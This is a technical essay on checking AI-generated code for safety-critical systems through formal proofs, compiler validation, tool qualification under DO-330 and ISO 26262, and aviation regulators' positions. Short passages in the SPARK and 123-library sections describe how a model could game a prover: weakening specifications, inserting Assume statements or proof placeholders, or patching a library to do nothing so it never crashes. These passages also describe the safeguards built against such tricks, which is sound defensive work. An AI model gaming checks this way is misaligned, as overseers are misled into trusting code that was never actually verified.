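Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation in 1998, while working with a tool that translated Signal, a language for control systems, into C. Any change to the translator would have meant redoing a proof of its correctness, so they checked each translation instead. After every run, a validator builds mathematical models of the source and the generated C and tries to prove that the C program behaves only in ways the source allows. The approach suits language models, which change much more often than translators do. But the validator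 can only check code against a source with an exact meaning, such as a Signal program, so someone must first rewrite an English requirement in a formal language.

Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues promoted certifying algorithms, which return evidence along with each answer. For example, an algorithm might report that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, and add that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071. The user checks that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 1071 and 462 must also divide 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071, which is 21, so no common divisor can be larger. Mehlhorn's group learned the value of such evidence when a test in its own software library, LEDA, gave wrong answers about whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines.

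CompCert, a C compiler for real programs, combines these ideas. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved in Rocq that its compiled code behaves as the source code prescribes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

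The register allocator was complicated, so the team left it unproved and checked its results. Early versions checked the graph colouring. Silvain Rideau and Leroy described a more general validator in 2010. It compares the code before and after allocation, working backwards through each function and tracking which register or memory slot must hold which variable. If the two versions don't match, compilation stops. Rideau and Leroy proved that whenever the validator accepts, the new code behaves like the old. The theorem about the whole compiler therefore holds even if the allocator has bugs, and it would still hold if a language model allocated the registers.

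### A bounded addition in SPARK

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof. Engineers can state what a function requires of its inputs (the precondition) and what it promises about its result (the postcondition). Suppose part of the elevator function adds a trim correction to the pilot's command and must keep the result between −1000 and 1000:

```ada
function Add_Trim (Stick, Trim : Integer) return Integer
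  with Pre  => Stick in -1000 .. 1000 and Trim in -1000 .. 1000,
       Post => Add_Trim'Result =
                 Integer'Max (-1000, Integer'Min (1000, Stick + Trim));
```

A model might write this body:

```ada
if Stick + Trim > 1000 then
   return 1000;
else
   return Stick + Trim;
end if;
```

SPARK's prover, GNATprove, turns each claim it has to establish into a formula called a proof obligation. The precondition guarantees that the sum lies between −2000 and 2000, so the addition cannot overflow. The first branch also meets the postcondition. For the second branch, with *s* for the stick and *t* for the trim, the prover must show:

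> If *s* + *t* ≤ 1000, then *s* + *t* = max(−1000, min(1000, *s* + *t*)).

This is false when *s* is −1000 and *t* is −1, because the left side of the equation is −1001 and the right side is −1000. GNATprove warns that the postcondition might fail, and the team can pass the warning back to the model. The repaired body handles the lower limit:

```ada
if Stick + Trim > 1000 then
   return 1000;
elsif Stick + Trim < -1000 then
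   return -1000;
else
   return Stick + Trim;
end if;
```

Every obligation is now provable. The faulty version gave the right answer for 3,503,501 of the 4,004,001 permitted pairs of inputs. Two tests, 600 + 600 and 10 + 10, would have executed all its code and passed. A competent tester would also have tried the lower limit, but the coverage figure would not have shown that this test was needed, because the code had no branch for that limit.

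The model could also have gotten the faulty body past the prover by weakening the specification. For example, the body would pass if the postcondition only required the result to be at most 1000. SPARK also has an Assume instruction that makes the prover take a statement as true, and Lean has a placeholder that stands in for a missing proof. The team must therefore prevent the model from changing the specification and reject any file that contains such shortcuts. A program can do both, but that program then becomes part of the checker.

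Provers differ in how much software the team has to trust. SPARK and Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier) pass formulas to automatic solvers, which are large programs. Users often have to help by adding annotations, such as a statement that remains true on every pass through a loop. The Dafny team built a tool in which a language model suggests these annotations and the verifier rejects any that are wrong. Rocq and Lean instead require a complete proof, which is more work for the generator but leaves a smaller checker to qualify.

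### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Writing complete proofs used to take a prohibitive amount of work. Developers spent about twenty person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

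The project got its specifications from existing tests. Many open-source libraries come with a fuzz harness, a short program that calls the library with random data to see whether it crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pipeline turns each harness into a theorem. It compiles the library and harness into one program for RISC-V processors, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes. It then combines this program with a mathematical model of the processor and of a Linux process to state that the program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel accepts or rejects it.

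If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and has to prove the theorem for the patched version. A model could easily cheat by patching the library to do nothing, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every change.

The pipeline produced proofs for 239 entry points, the harness functions that receive the random data, and found hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines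 per instruction. No team could review proofs of that length, and Lim and colleagues say the proofs need essentially no review. People still have to trust the theorem statement, the harness, the model of the processor and operating system, the Rocq checker, and the computer the checker runs on.

The theorems show that the program ends normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, which is less than the word "verified" suggests. Some harnesses also test other properties, such as whether decompressing a compressed file restores the original, and the proof then covers those too. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamically linked code and misbehaving hardware as outside the model.

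Lim and colleagues also object that a harness typically calls the library in only one way. In their example, a small library reads data from a stream. Its harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and the program can be proved free of crashes. But a legitimate user who reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream makes the library read 16 bytes beyond the end. They propose harnesses that cover every permitted sequence of calls and have released them for 29 libraries. Proofs using these harnesses are harder because they have to handle sequences of any length.

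The absence of crashes is useful evidence, but it is only a small part of what developers of safety-critical software must show. An elevator function that always returned zero would never crash. OpenNET reports that, in the same project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib compression conforms to the published standard for the format. That result is closer to what an aircraft developer needs.

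### Kernels, encryption and compression

Other teams published machine-written proofs in the second half of 2026. Several of these proofs cover what the software does, not only whether it crashes.

| Software | What the proof covers | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|
| xv6, a small teaching operating system | behaviour of the compiled kernel and a program running on it | 1.6 million lines of Rocq |
| libsignal, the Signal messenger's encryption library | secrecy and authentication in compiled code for 64-bit Arm processors | 6.5 million lines of Lean |
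| liblzma, a compression library | memory safety of parts of the decoder | 22 theorems about C functions |

The proofs are again much longer than the software. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of source code, so there are about 240 lines of proof for each line of code. The researchers did not inspect the proofs, but they chose the theorem. They stress that they proved a precise statement, not a vague claim that the kernel is free of bugs.

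People also kept control of the specifications in the other two projects. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents worked on one decoder function over 1,595 sessions, while people kept authority over the models and specifications. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent under human guidance to write the specifications for libsignal. Other agents wrote the proofs, which counted only if Lean's kernel checked them against the approved specification. The 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, or about one line in 250.

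The proofs for xv6, libsignal and the 123 libraries apply to machine code. A compiler error would make such a proof fail, so the compiler can be treated as another untrusted generator. These proofs require a detailed model of the processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar proof for an ordinary Linux program on the x86 processors used in most PCs, whose instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V. The technique therefore works on more than one type of processor, but an aircraft project would need a trustworthy model of the processor it uses.

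### Formal checks on vibe-coded controllers

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) aimed more directly at safety-critical work. Their system, FORGE, adds formal checks to vibe coding, in which a developer describes a program in plain language and accepts the AI's code with little review. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java, and FORGE extracts a mathematical model of its operating modes and the transitions between them. Dafny then checks each transition against its precondition and postcondition. FDR4 searches the whole controller for deadlocks (states it can never leave) and endless internal loops. Isabelle, a proof assistant, proves further properties of the extracted model.

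FORGE sends each failure back to the model as a correction. For instance, Dafny may be unable to prove that the controller enters avoidance mode whenever a certain condition holds, because a higher-priority branch can put it in a different mode. FORGE translates this into a prompt that identifies the Java code and suggests a fix. A separate audit catches proofs that succeeded because there was nothing to prove, such as one whose required property was "True".

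The researchers tested FORGE on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The generated Java ranged from 221 to 618 lines. All 15 runs, five per controller, ended with code that passed every check, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. When the model received compiler errors but no verifier feedback, its code failed verification every time. The comparison suggests that the verifiers' feedback, rather than repeated attempts alone, led to success on these three small controllers.

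For certification, the weak point is the step from Java to the formal models. Roughly 9,200 lines of conversion programs produce what the three tools check, and a mistake there could hide a fault in the Java. These programs would have to be qualified along with the provers, so FORGE's checker is not small. The restrictions on the Java help, since they bar the language model from using constructs that the conversion cannot handle faithfully. But FORGE also derives the Dafny conditions from its representation of the Java code, so if the language model misinterpreted a requirement, both the code and the conditions could be wrong. Wei and colleagues count it as an advantage that developers never have to read the formal models, but on a certified project somebody would have to compare those conditions with the original requirements. The researchers describe their evidence as a step toward certification.

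### GNAT Foundry

AdaCore, which sells programming tools for critical software, has turned the approach into a commercial product, GNAT Foundry, that combines AI code generation with SPARK proof. In its November 2026 post *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, headlined "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code", AdaCore promises that the product proves every line.

How much this means depends on what the team uses SPARK to prove. Guidance by AdaCore and the defence company Thales distinguishes several levels. At the "silver" level, the prover shows that the program has no run-time errors such as overflows or accesses outside an array. At "gold" it also proves selected important properties, and at "platinum" the complete functional specification. The faulty version of Add_Trim would pass at the silver level, because all its arithmetic stays within range.

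AdaCore sells the checker, SPARK Pro, so it benefits if customers conclude that the checker is the tool to trust. This doesn't weaken the logical argument, but it is a reason to want independent figures on how many of a real project's requirements engineers can express as SPARK conditions and how long that takes.

### What a proof can replace in aviation

RTCA published a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, alongside DO-178C in 2011. It allows an applicant to use mathematical analysis to meet objectives that would otherwise require reviews or tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The applicant must also justify the assumptions behind the analysis and show that the formal specification correctly expresses the original requirement. These conditions concern the method and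 its use, so a language model's proof can meet them as well as a mathematician's.

The prover needs qualification under DO-330 if the applicant relies on its result. Because it can miss errors but not introduce them, it needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 at software levels A and B if the applicant also uses the result to skip other work. For example, a team might prove that a divisor is never zero and then omit the code for handling a zero divisor, along with its tests. Both TQLs are far less demanding than the TQL-1 required for a trusted code generator at level A. The qualification covers a particular version of the prover, so the team can replace the language model without requalifying the prover.

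Applicants have to qualify everything that contributes to the verdict. For SPARK, that includes the program that turns source code into formulas and, unless something else checks their answers, the solvers. An AI reviewer that reads code and reports no problems would not serve as the checker, because it doesn't follow fixed rules that could be shown to be sound.

The automotive standard leads to a similar result. A sound checker strongly supports giving the generator the detection grade TD1 for errors that the specification covers, and so leaving the generator unqualified. The checker, like any tool that reviews code, is at TCL3 unless a later step would reveal its mistakes.

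A proof about source code does not show that the compiled program behaves the same way. Under DO-333, the applicant can claim credit for the compiled code by showing that the compiler preserves the proven property, and CompCert's theorem is evidence of this kind. The applicant can also analyse the compiled code directly, for which machine-code proofs like those for libsignal would be evidence. Otherwise, the applicant has to test the compiled code.

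Structural coverage also needs a substitute, because a proof does not run the code. The applicant has to show that the analysis covers each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary parts. This is easy for Add_Trim, because the postcondition fixes the result for every permitted input. It is much harder for a large program with requirements such as "respond smoothly", and the developers would probably prove some parts and test the rest.

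DO-333 always requires some tests on the target computer, because a proof depends on assumptions about the processor, sensors and timing that can only be checked on the real equipment. Engineers working on the elevator function could drop the low-level tests of Add_Trim if they also covered its compiled code. They would still have to run the complete software on the flight computer to confirm that the stick's signal arrives in the expected range and units, that the calculation finishes on time, and that the command reaches the actuator.

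Airbus used proof in this way before DO-333 existed. Its engineers used a prover called Caveat to replace unit tests with proofs for some of the A380's software. People wrote both the code and the formal conditions. A language model can now write the code and much of the proof, so the main manual work left is writing and reviewing the formal specification. The approach saves effort only where that work takes less time than the reviews and tests the proof replaces.

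## The view that a learned tool can itself be qualified for a narrow use

A prover can check only what someone has written in formal notation, and many questions in a code review depend on requirements in plain English. A third group of engineers would let a language model answer some of these questions, and would qualify it for one narrow job at a time. They start from the rule that qualification covers only a stated use. According to TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026), the greater the risks a tool's errors create, the more dependable it has to be for that use. They conclude that a team can freeze one model and test it on one bounded task, without specifying or testing everything the model can do.

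The tool doesn't have to be simple either. LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, describes its software as large, evolving and highly configurable in a presentation on tool qualification, but many vendors have privately qualified compilers based on it.

Slotosch argues in *Using AI Agents in Contract-Based Design* that AI agents used as development tools "can be assessed under existing ISO 26262 guidelines". This is a limited claim, because an assessment can still end at TCL1, which means checking everything the agent produces. Seres doubts that DO-330 qualification is feasible yet, but wants separate models trained and verified for each specific use. Qt, which sells the code analyser Axivion, disagrees: "Current generative AI models cannot meet this bar." Qt keeps AI out of Axivion's analysis engine and uses it only to explain, suggest and prioritise.

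### A model that looks for missing range checks

Suppose braking software must reject any pressure reading outside 0 to 200 bar before using it. A conventional analyser can find code that reads past the end of an array, because the array's size is in the code, but it can't detect that this pressure check is missing if the limit appears only in a requirement written in English.

A language model could do this job. In a hypothetical project, it receives one C function and the requirements that apply to it, and lists every external input the function uses without first checking its upper and lower limits. The team runs the model on its own computers and keeps the parameters, prompt, settings and serving software unchanged. When the model lists nothing, engineers don't repeat this check, but they still review everything else about the function.

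The model would get the same grades as the AI reviewer of the elevator function. In a car, it would be TCL3 unless later tests would reveal the missing check. In an aircraft, it would be TQL-5, or TQL-4 at levels A and B if the team also dropped its tests with out-of-range inputs.

### The four automotive methods

**Confidence from use** is the easiest evidence to collect, but it would be misleading for this model. The method depends on a systematic record of malfunctions, and engineers report the false alarms they see but not the missing range checks they don't know about. The team could trace every range fault found in later tests and check whether the model had passed the function, but that record would take a long time to build up and would include only the misses that somebody eventually found.

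**Evaluation of the development process** is easiest for a team that trains a small model itself, because it can document where the examples came from, who labelled them and how it chose the final version. A team that starts from a commercial language model will lack most of these records for the original training. Even good records are weaker evidence for a trained model than for an ordinary program. In a well-run software project, reviewers compare each part of the tool with a requirement, but nobody does this for a model's parameters because no parameter corresponds to a requirement.

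**Validation** suits the model best. The team tests the model against its stated requirements, analyses the failures and examines how it behaves under abnormal conditions. For the range-check model, these would include a truncated file, a function too long for the model to process, and a comment falsely claiming that the caller has already checked the value. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, points out that users can validate open-source tools themselves because they have the source code, though this takes considerable effort. A model with published parameters offers part of this advantage, since users can run it as often as they like but can't learn what rule it follows by reading the parameters.

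**Development under a safety standard** is hard even for conventional tools, because no safety standard fully applies to them and suppliers select the relevant parts. The program that reads the C files and runs the model could be developed this way. For the model itself, a supplier might use parts of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI inside vehicles. Validas suggests turning the data properties in that document, such as completeness and representativeness, into lists of possible errors. For example, a training set with no functions that handle two related limits would have a known weakness. Using these lists would improve the training data, but the team would still have to test whether the model had learned the task.

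At ASIL D, a service record and a process evaluation count for less, so the case for the range-check model would rest mainly on validation.

### The aviation requirements

TQL-5 is the most promising level for a learned reviewer because it requires little evidence about a tool's internals. Most of the evidence concerns how the tool behaves in the project that uses it.

| Evidence under DO-330 | What the team could supply | Main difficulty |
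|---|---|---|
| Operational requirements | The task, the permitted inputs and the cases the model must not handle | Borderline cases, such as a check made by the calling function |
| Tests in the operational environment | Results from the frozen model on functions with known answers | No finite list of cases covers the task |
| Fixed configuration | Stored copies of the parameters, prompt, settings and serving software | Out of the team's hands if a vendor hosts the model |
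| Known problems | The kinds of function in which the model missed checks | Unclear where each kind begins and ends |
| At TQL-4: requirements for all the tool's functions | A description of the surrounding program | A general model has abilities nobody has listed |
| At TQL-1: coverage of the tool's own code | Coverage of the serving software | Nearly every input runs the same instructions |

The operational requirements must define how the model handles borderline cases. AUMOVIO's engineers often left out a guard because the calling function had already made the check, and the range-check model would need a rule for such functions. The team might require the model to report the input anyway, or might supply the calling function as well. *ESBMC* describes these requirements as covering both the tool's intended behaviour and its coverage boundaries, so the team can also exclude cases the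 model handles badly.

This gives a narrow tool a practical advantage, because the team can keep narrowing the task until the model does it well. If tests show that the model often misses a check when another file defines the limits, for example, a conventional filter can send every such function to an engineer. But the filter only covers weaknesses the team has found, and a small change in how a function is written may expose another.

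The TQL-5 rows don't exclude a learned tool in principle, although an authority would have to agree that the tests were sufficient. TQL-4 is harder because of the model's unlisted abilities. A model trained only to look for range checks would have fewer unlisted abilities, which supports Seres's preference for specialised models. TQL-1, the grade for a trusted code generator at level A, looks unattainable. Testers use coverage to find the parts of an ordinary program they haven't tried, but a single test can run almost all the instructions in a neural network, so high coverage wouldn't show that the network had been tested thoroughly.

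### How many clean trials are needed

Without a list of cases to work through, the team has to estimate from a sample how often the model fails. Suppose it overlooks a fraction *p* of the missing checks. The chance that it finds all of them in *n* independent test cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the team needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

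> *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*

| Claimed upper limit on the miss rate | Test cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

A good model can easily fail such a test. One that overlooks 1 missing check in 10,000 would have about a 26% chance of at least one miss in 2,995 cases. A plan that allows one miss needs about 4,740 cases to support the same claim. The team has to choose the plan before testing and use new cases for each attempt. If it adjusts the prompt after a miss and repeats the old cases, it learns only that the model now handles those cases.

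Every test case must be a function that lacks a check, because a correct function has no defect for the tool to miss. If one function in 50 lacks a check, finding 2,995 examples in ordinary code means going through about 150,000 functions. Deleting checks from correct code is much faster and leaves no doubt about what is missing. However, a deliberate deletion may be easier to spot than a check an engineer forgot because the requirement was confusing.

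The test cases must also resemble the model's actual work. Suppose the model overlooks 10% of missing checks that involve a limit on the difference between two sensor readings. If such checks make up 0.5% of the test cases and the model handles everything else perfectly, it has about a 22% chance of passing all 2,995. On a project where they make up 5% of the missing checks, it would miss 1 in 200, five times the limit the team had claimed. Similarly, thousands of near-copies of one function may provide little more evidence than a single copy.

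Mistakes in judging the results can be just as damaging. Suppose experts label functions from a real project and overlook 1 in every 200 missing checks, and the model overlooks the same ones. Because the experts marked those functions as correct, the test could show no misses even though the true miss rate was 1 in 200. Finally, the calculation applies only to the model the team tested, so a replacement needs new trials.

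### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that demonstrating the failure rates people associate with aircraft would take too many trials to be practical. A rate of one failure in a billion hours corresponds to an average of more than 114,000 years between failures on one machine. Using many machines shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. This assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming that would take as much testing as the method was supposed to avoid.

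Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They showed that someone who starts with no particular opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should expect only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after 2,995 clean cases the range-check model has about a 91% chance of getting the next 300 right, but only about a 50% chance of getting the next 2,995 right. Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, could supply the missing confidence, and found that it fell far short.

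These limits matter less for a development tool than for a flight computer. The computer has to work for millions of hours across a fleet, whereas the range-check model examines each function in a project perhaps a few times. A failure rate far too high for flight controls may therefore be acceptable for the tool. However, a fault that the tool misses is present in every vehicle running the software.

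### What failure rate would be enough

A learned tool needs an estimated failure rate because its failures don't correspond to a published list of rules. Authorities don't grade conventional tools by failure rate. Compiler testers work through the rules of the language, so their tests are not a random sample, and passing them all doesn't show how often the compiler fails.

The acceptable error rate depends on whether the tool can insert errors or only miss them. Consider a project with 10,000 functions, 200 of which lack a range check. A reviewer that overlooks one missing check in 1,000 would leave an average of 0.2 missing checks undetected. A generator that gets one function in 1,000 wrong would leave an average of 10 faulty functions if nobody checked its output. For a 95% chance of leaving no faults, the reviewer would need a miss rate of about 1 in 3,900, and the generator an error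 rate of about 1 in 195,000. Demonstrating these rates would take about 11,700 cases without an error for the reviewer and 584,000 for the generator.

The reviewer benefits because most of the code was already correct. That advantage shrinks if another model writes the code and leaves out more checks. If 2,000 were missing instead of 200, the same reviewer would overlook two on average. The model might also leave out different kinds of checks than engineers do, in which case tests on human-written code would be a poor guide to the reviewer's miss rate on generated code. A team that qualified the reviewer for its engineers' code would have to repeat at least part of the qualification before using it on generated code.

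A team can also tune an AI reviewer to miss as little as possible and accept more false alarms. Di Miscio and Saracino recommend this because an unnecessary second look takes little effort. But a model that flagged every function would pass any test that counted only misses. Andrew Johnson of the chip designer Imagination Technologies, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Limiting AI/ML Tools To Ensure Physical AI Safety, Security*, wants to know both whether a verification tool detects errors and whether it reports false ones. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 10% would produce 980 false reports alongside about 200 real ones, enough to make engineers careless about all of them.

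The most useful official benchmark is the aviation rule that a tool must give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. The team could have its engineers and the model examine the same functions. Suppose the engineers found 85% of the missing checks and the model found 97%. The team could establish that difference with a few hundred cases, far fewer than the 2,995 needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. It would still have to look at which missing checks the model overlooked, because that 3% could be the dangerous ones.

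### A learned tool that regulators have qualified

Drug regulators have qualified a learned tool by this kind of comparison, although it reads liver biopsies instead of code. PathAI's AIM-NASH estimates the severity of MASH, a fatty liver disease, in clinical trials. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted it in March 2025 (Reuters, *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease*, 2025). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified it that December and calls it the first AI drug development tool the agency has qualified (FDA, 2025).

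EMA's *DRAFT Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2024) defines the permitted use narrowly. The tool may score fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring in biopsies from phase 2 and phase 3 trials, using slides scanned with one model of scanner. A pathologist examines each slide and accepts or rejects each score. PathAI, the developer, set its acceptance criteria in advance, tested the models on slides kept out of training, and then locked the models before the main validation.

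For that validation, two expert readers scored each biopsy, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers compared how closely the tool and individual pathologists agreed with the resulting scores. They had decided beforehand how much worse the tool could do and still pass. In the final clinical test, the tool met that standard on fat and scarring, and did better than the pathologists on inflammation and swollen cells, the two features on which pathologists disagree most.

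The qualification gives the tool something much like certification credit. According to EMA, trials usually rely on a consensus of three pathologists, but only one needs to verify the tool's readings. The agency accepted this without requiring a near-zero error rate because the human process was also unreliable. It qualified only the locked model and warned that major changes might require a new qualification.

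The range-check model would have to be more trustworthy than AIM-NASH, because a pathologist still looks at every slide AIM-NASH scores, whereas no engineer would repeat the model's check on a function it had passed. A wrong score is also only one of hundreds in a trial, and random errors partly cancel out, but a single missing range check that goes undetected could cause an accident.

### Certificates for software tools

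Certificates for AI in software engineering cover less than their headlines may suggest. The German testing company TÜV SÜD certified Embold, a code analyser that combines machine learning with statistical and conventional methods. Embold Technologies' *TÜV SÜD Certifies Code Analyzer Platform Embold for Smart Software* identifies the certified product as version 1.7.x and the scheme as Smart Software with a functional safety module. The announcement describes no separate assessment of the machine learning component, so a user can't infer from it that TÜV SÜD found that part reliable enough to replace a reviewer.

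A certificate may also cover an organisation. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, for the management processes at a research and development centre of the Chinese car maker Dongfeng. The certificate covers how Dongfeng develops AI for vehicles and does not qualify any AI tool its engineers might use to write or check code.

TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* comes closer to what supporters of narrow qualification want. The scheme certifies that a machine-learning application is robust, safe and suitable for defined uses. It is limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A small model trained on C functions labelled as having or lacking a range check would fit that description better than a general language model. The certificate could support a validation argument, but the project would still need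 to show that its own use and conditions matched the certified ones.

Buyers have to read certificates carefully even for conventional tools. Siemens warns that a tool does not "achieve" a tool confidence level, so claims that one has are misleading. The exida (2025) report on OEMx, a safety engineering tool, covers version 2.5 and all later versions. Such an open-ended range would be hard to defend for a learned tool, because retraining can change its answer to any input.

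Vendors of AI testing tools have mostly avoided the problem by leaving the final decision to people. eeNews Europe reports that Vector's test tool VectorCAST 2026 uses language models to interpret requirements and generate tests, but that Vector designed the results for human review. None of these certificates allows engineers to skip a check because a learned model has found nothing wrong with the code. According to Charrier, the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, so more specific rules may follow.

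## What aviation and space authorities have said

Aviation and space authorities have published a great deal about AI that is part of the aircraft, such as a neural network that recognises a runway for the pilot and has to work on every approach. They have published very little about AI used to develop software, such as a language model that writes the elevator function, where only the resulting code goes on board. Most of their AI documents therefore leave open whether a company may rely on a language model while developing conventional software.

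### EASA's statement on AI-based tools

The clearest statement on tools is a paragraph in a short discussion paper that EASA (2026) presented to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026. EASA wants a risk-based filter, specific to each area of aviation, to determine which AI-based tools "used by approved organisations" need qualification. Tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organisation relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

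This is essentially the DO-178C rule on unverified output, applied to AI and worded slightly more strictly. The words "fully" and "independently" would make it hard for a team to claim the exemption if it reviews only a sample of the generated code or leaves the review to the engineer who wrote the prompt. The phrase "may not require" also lets an authority ask for qualification anyway.

EASA's second sentence matters more to supporters of narrow qualification, because there EASA assumes that an organisation can qualify an AI-based tool. Many engineers doubt this. But EASA doesn't explain in the paper how to qualify one. It doesn't mention DO-330 or describe the evidence a learned tool would need, and it acknowledges elsewhere that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

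The paragraph's scope is also unclear. Approved organisations in European aviation include aircraft designers as well as airlines and maintenance firms, so the paragraph could cover a design office's code generator. However, EASA never mentions code generators or software verification, and may have been thinking mainly of tools used in operations. An earlier EASA event programme scheduled a panel on "AI-based operational tools within approved Aviation Organisations" shortly after a Lufthansa presentation on a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model.

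The paper has no legal force. EASA offered it as a contribution to international discussion and asked the conference to note its work on AI. A European company that writes airborne software still has to follow the existing guidance on DO-178C and DO-330.

### EASA's draft rules and Concept Paper

EASA treats AI-based tools separately from its better-known work on AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* divides the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027 into rulemaking, a third issue of its AI Concept Paper, and AI-based tools.

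As part of this rulemaking, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, open for comment for three months. According to EASA, the NPA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to a section of the EU's AI Act. The proposal is not yet binding.

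EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, bases it on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, which covers AI at levels 1 and 2. EASA assigns these levels by how an AI system works with its human end user. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. The scale suits a cockpit assistant better than a code generator, because a code generator's user is an engineer and it affects the flight only through code that the engineer may not have checked.

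EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft guidance adds level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge). EASA's summaries of the draft and of the NPA mention neither code generators nor the qualification of development tools.

EASA's wider plans mention language models. Waller's slides list them among the technologies that need guidance, as an example of hybrid AI, which mixes machine learning with symbolic methods. EASA also put them on the programme of its AI Days in September 2026 as an emerging technology. Neither mention concerns using them to write airborne software.

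### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed on 23 July 2024, sets priorities but creates no requirements. Most of it covers AI on board aircraft. A shorter part, on using AI to improve safety, directly addresses the use of AI in the tools and processes companies use to develop aircraft and show that they are safe, but only as a subject for research.

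In that part, the FAA acknowledges that its existing regulations and guidance were not written with AI in mind, but considers them general enough to apply to it. Companies remain responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance, however they created the material they submit. An applicant therefore can't excuse a faulty elevator function by saying that a language model wrote it, though the FAA doesn't forbid using the model.

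One of the general principles in the FAA's roadmap is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The FAA was mainly concerned that pilots might expect a system that talks like a colleague to fail in the same ways as a colleague. The principle also limits how far a language model can be compared to an untrusted programmer. The comparison is useful for deciding how to check the code, but a programmer can be held accountable for a mistake, whereas the FAA assigns responsibility for an AI system to the people who design and maintain it.

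The FAA's second priority for AI in safety work, after analyzing safety data, was software development, software testing and requirements tracing. It suggested that language models trained on industry standards might automate these tasks with more assurance than people doing them by hand, because people also make mistakes. It also warned that a model might invent material or fail to meet some criteria. In the longer term, it hoped that a model could read all the documents on an aircraft and find gaps that no single person could. The FAA expected research on AI for safety to demonstrate feasibility between 2027 and 2030.

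In its roadmap, the FAA lists DO-330 among several existing standards that the industry might apply or extend to AI, but it doesn't suggest what an extension would contain.

It did plan two documents that could affect development teams, with drafts of both due in the last quarter of 2024:

- a policy statement asking applicants to disclose early if they plan to use AI in their systems "or in the development of documents", and to discuss a route to certification;
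- a policy memo on AI and machine learning "used in the development of airborne systems and equipment", with a list of points for the FAA and the applicant to discuss.

The roadmap lists the memo under AI in the aircraft, although the memo's title seems to refer to code generators. The memo's list would contribute to an issue paper, in which the FAA records how it and an applicant will handle an unusual question on one project. A company seeking credit for a learned tool would probably have to negotiate this way too.

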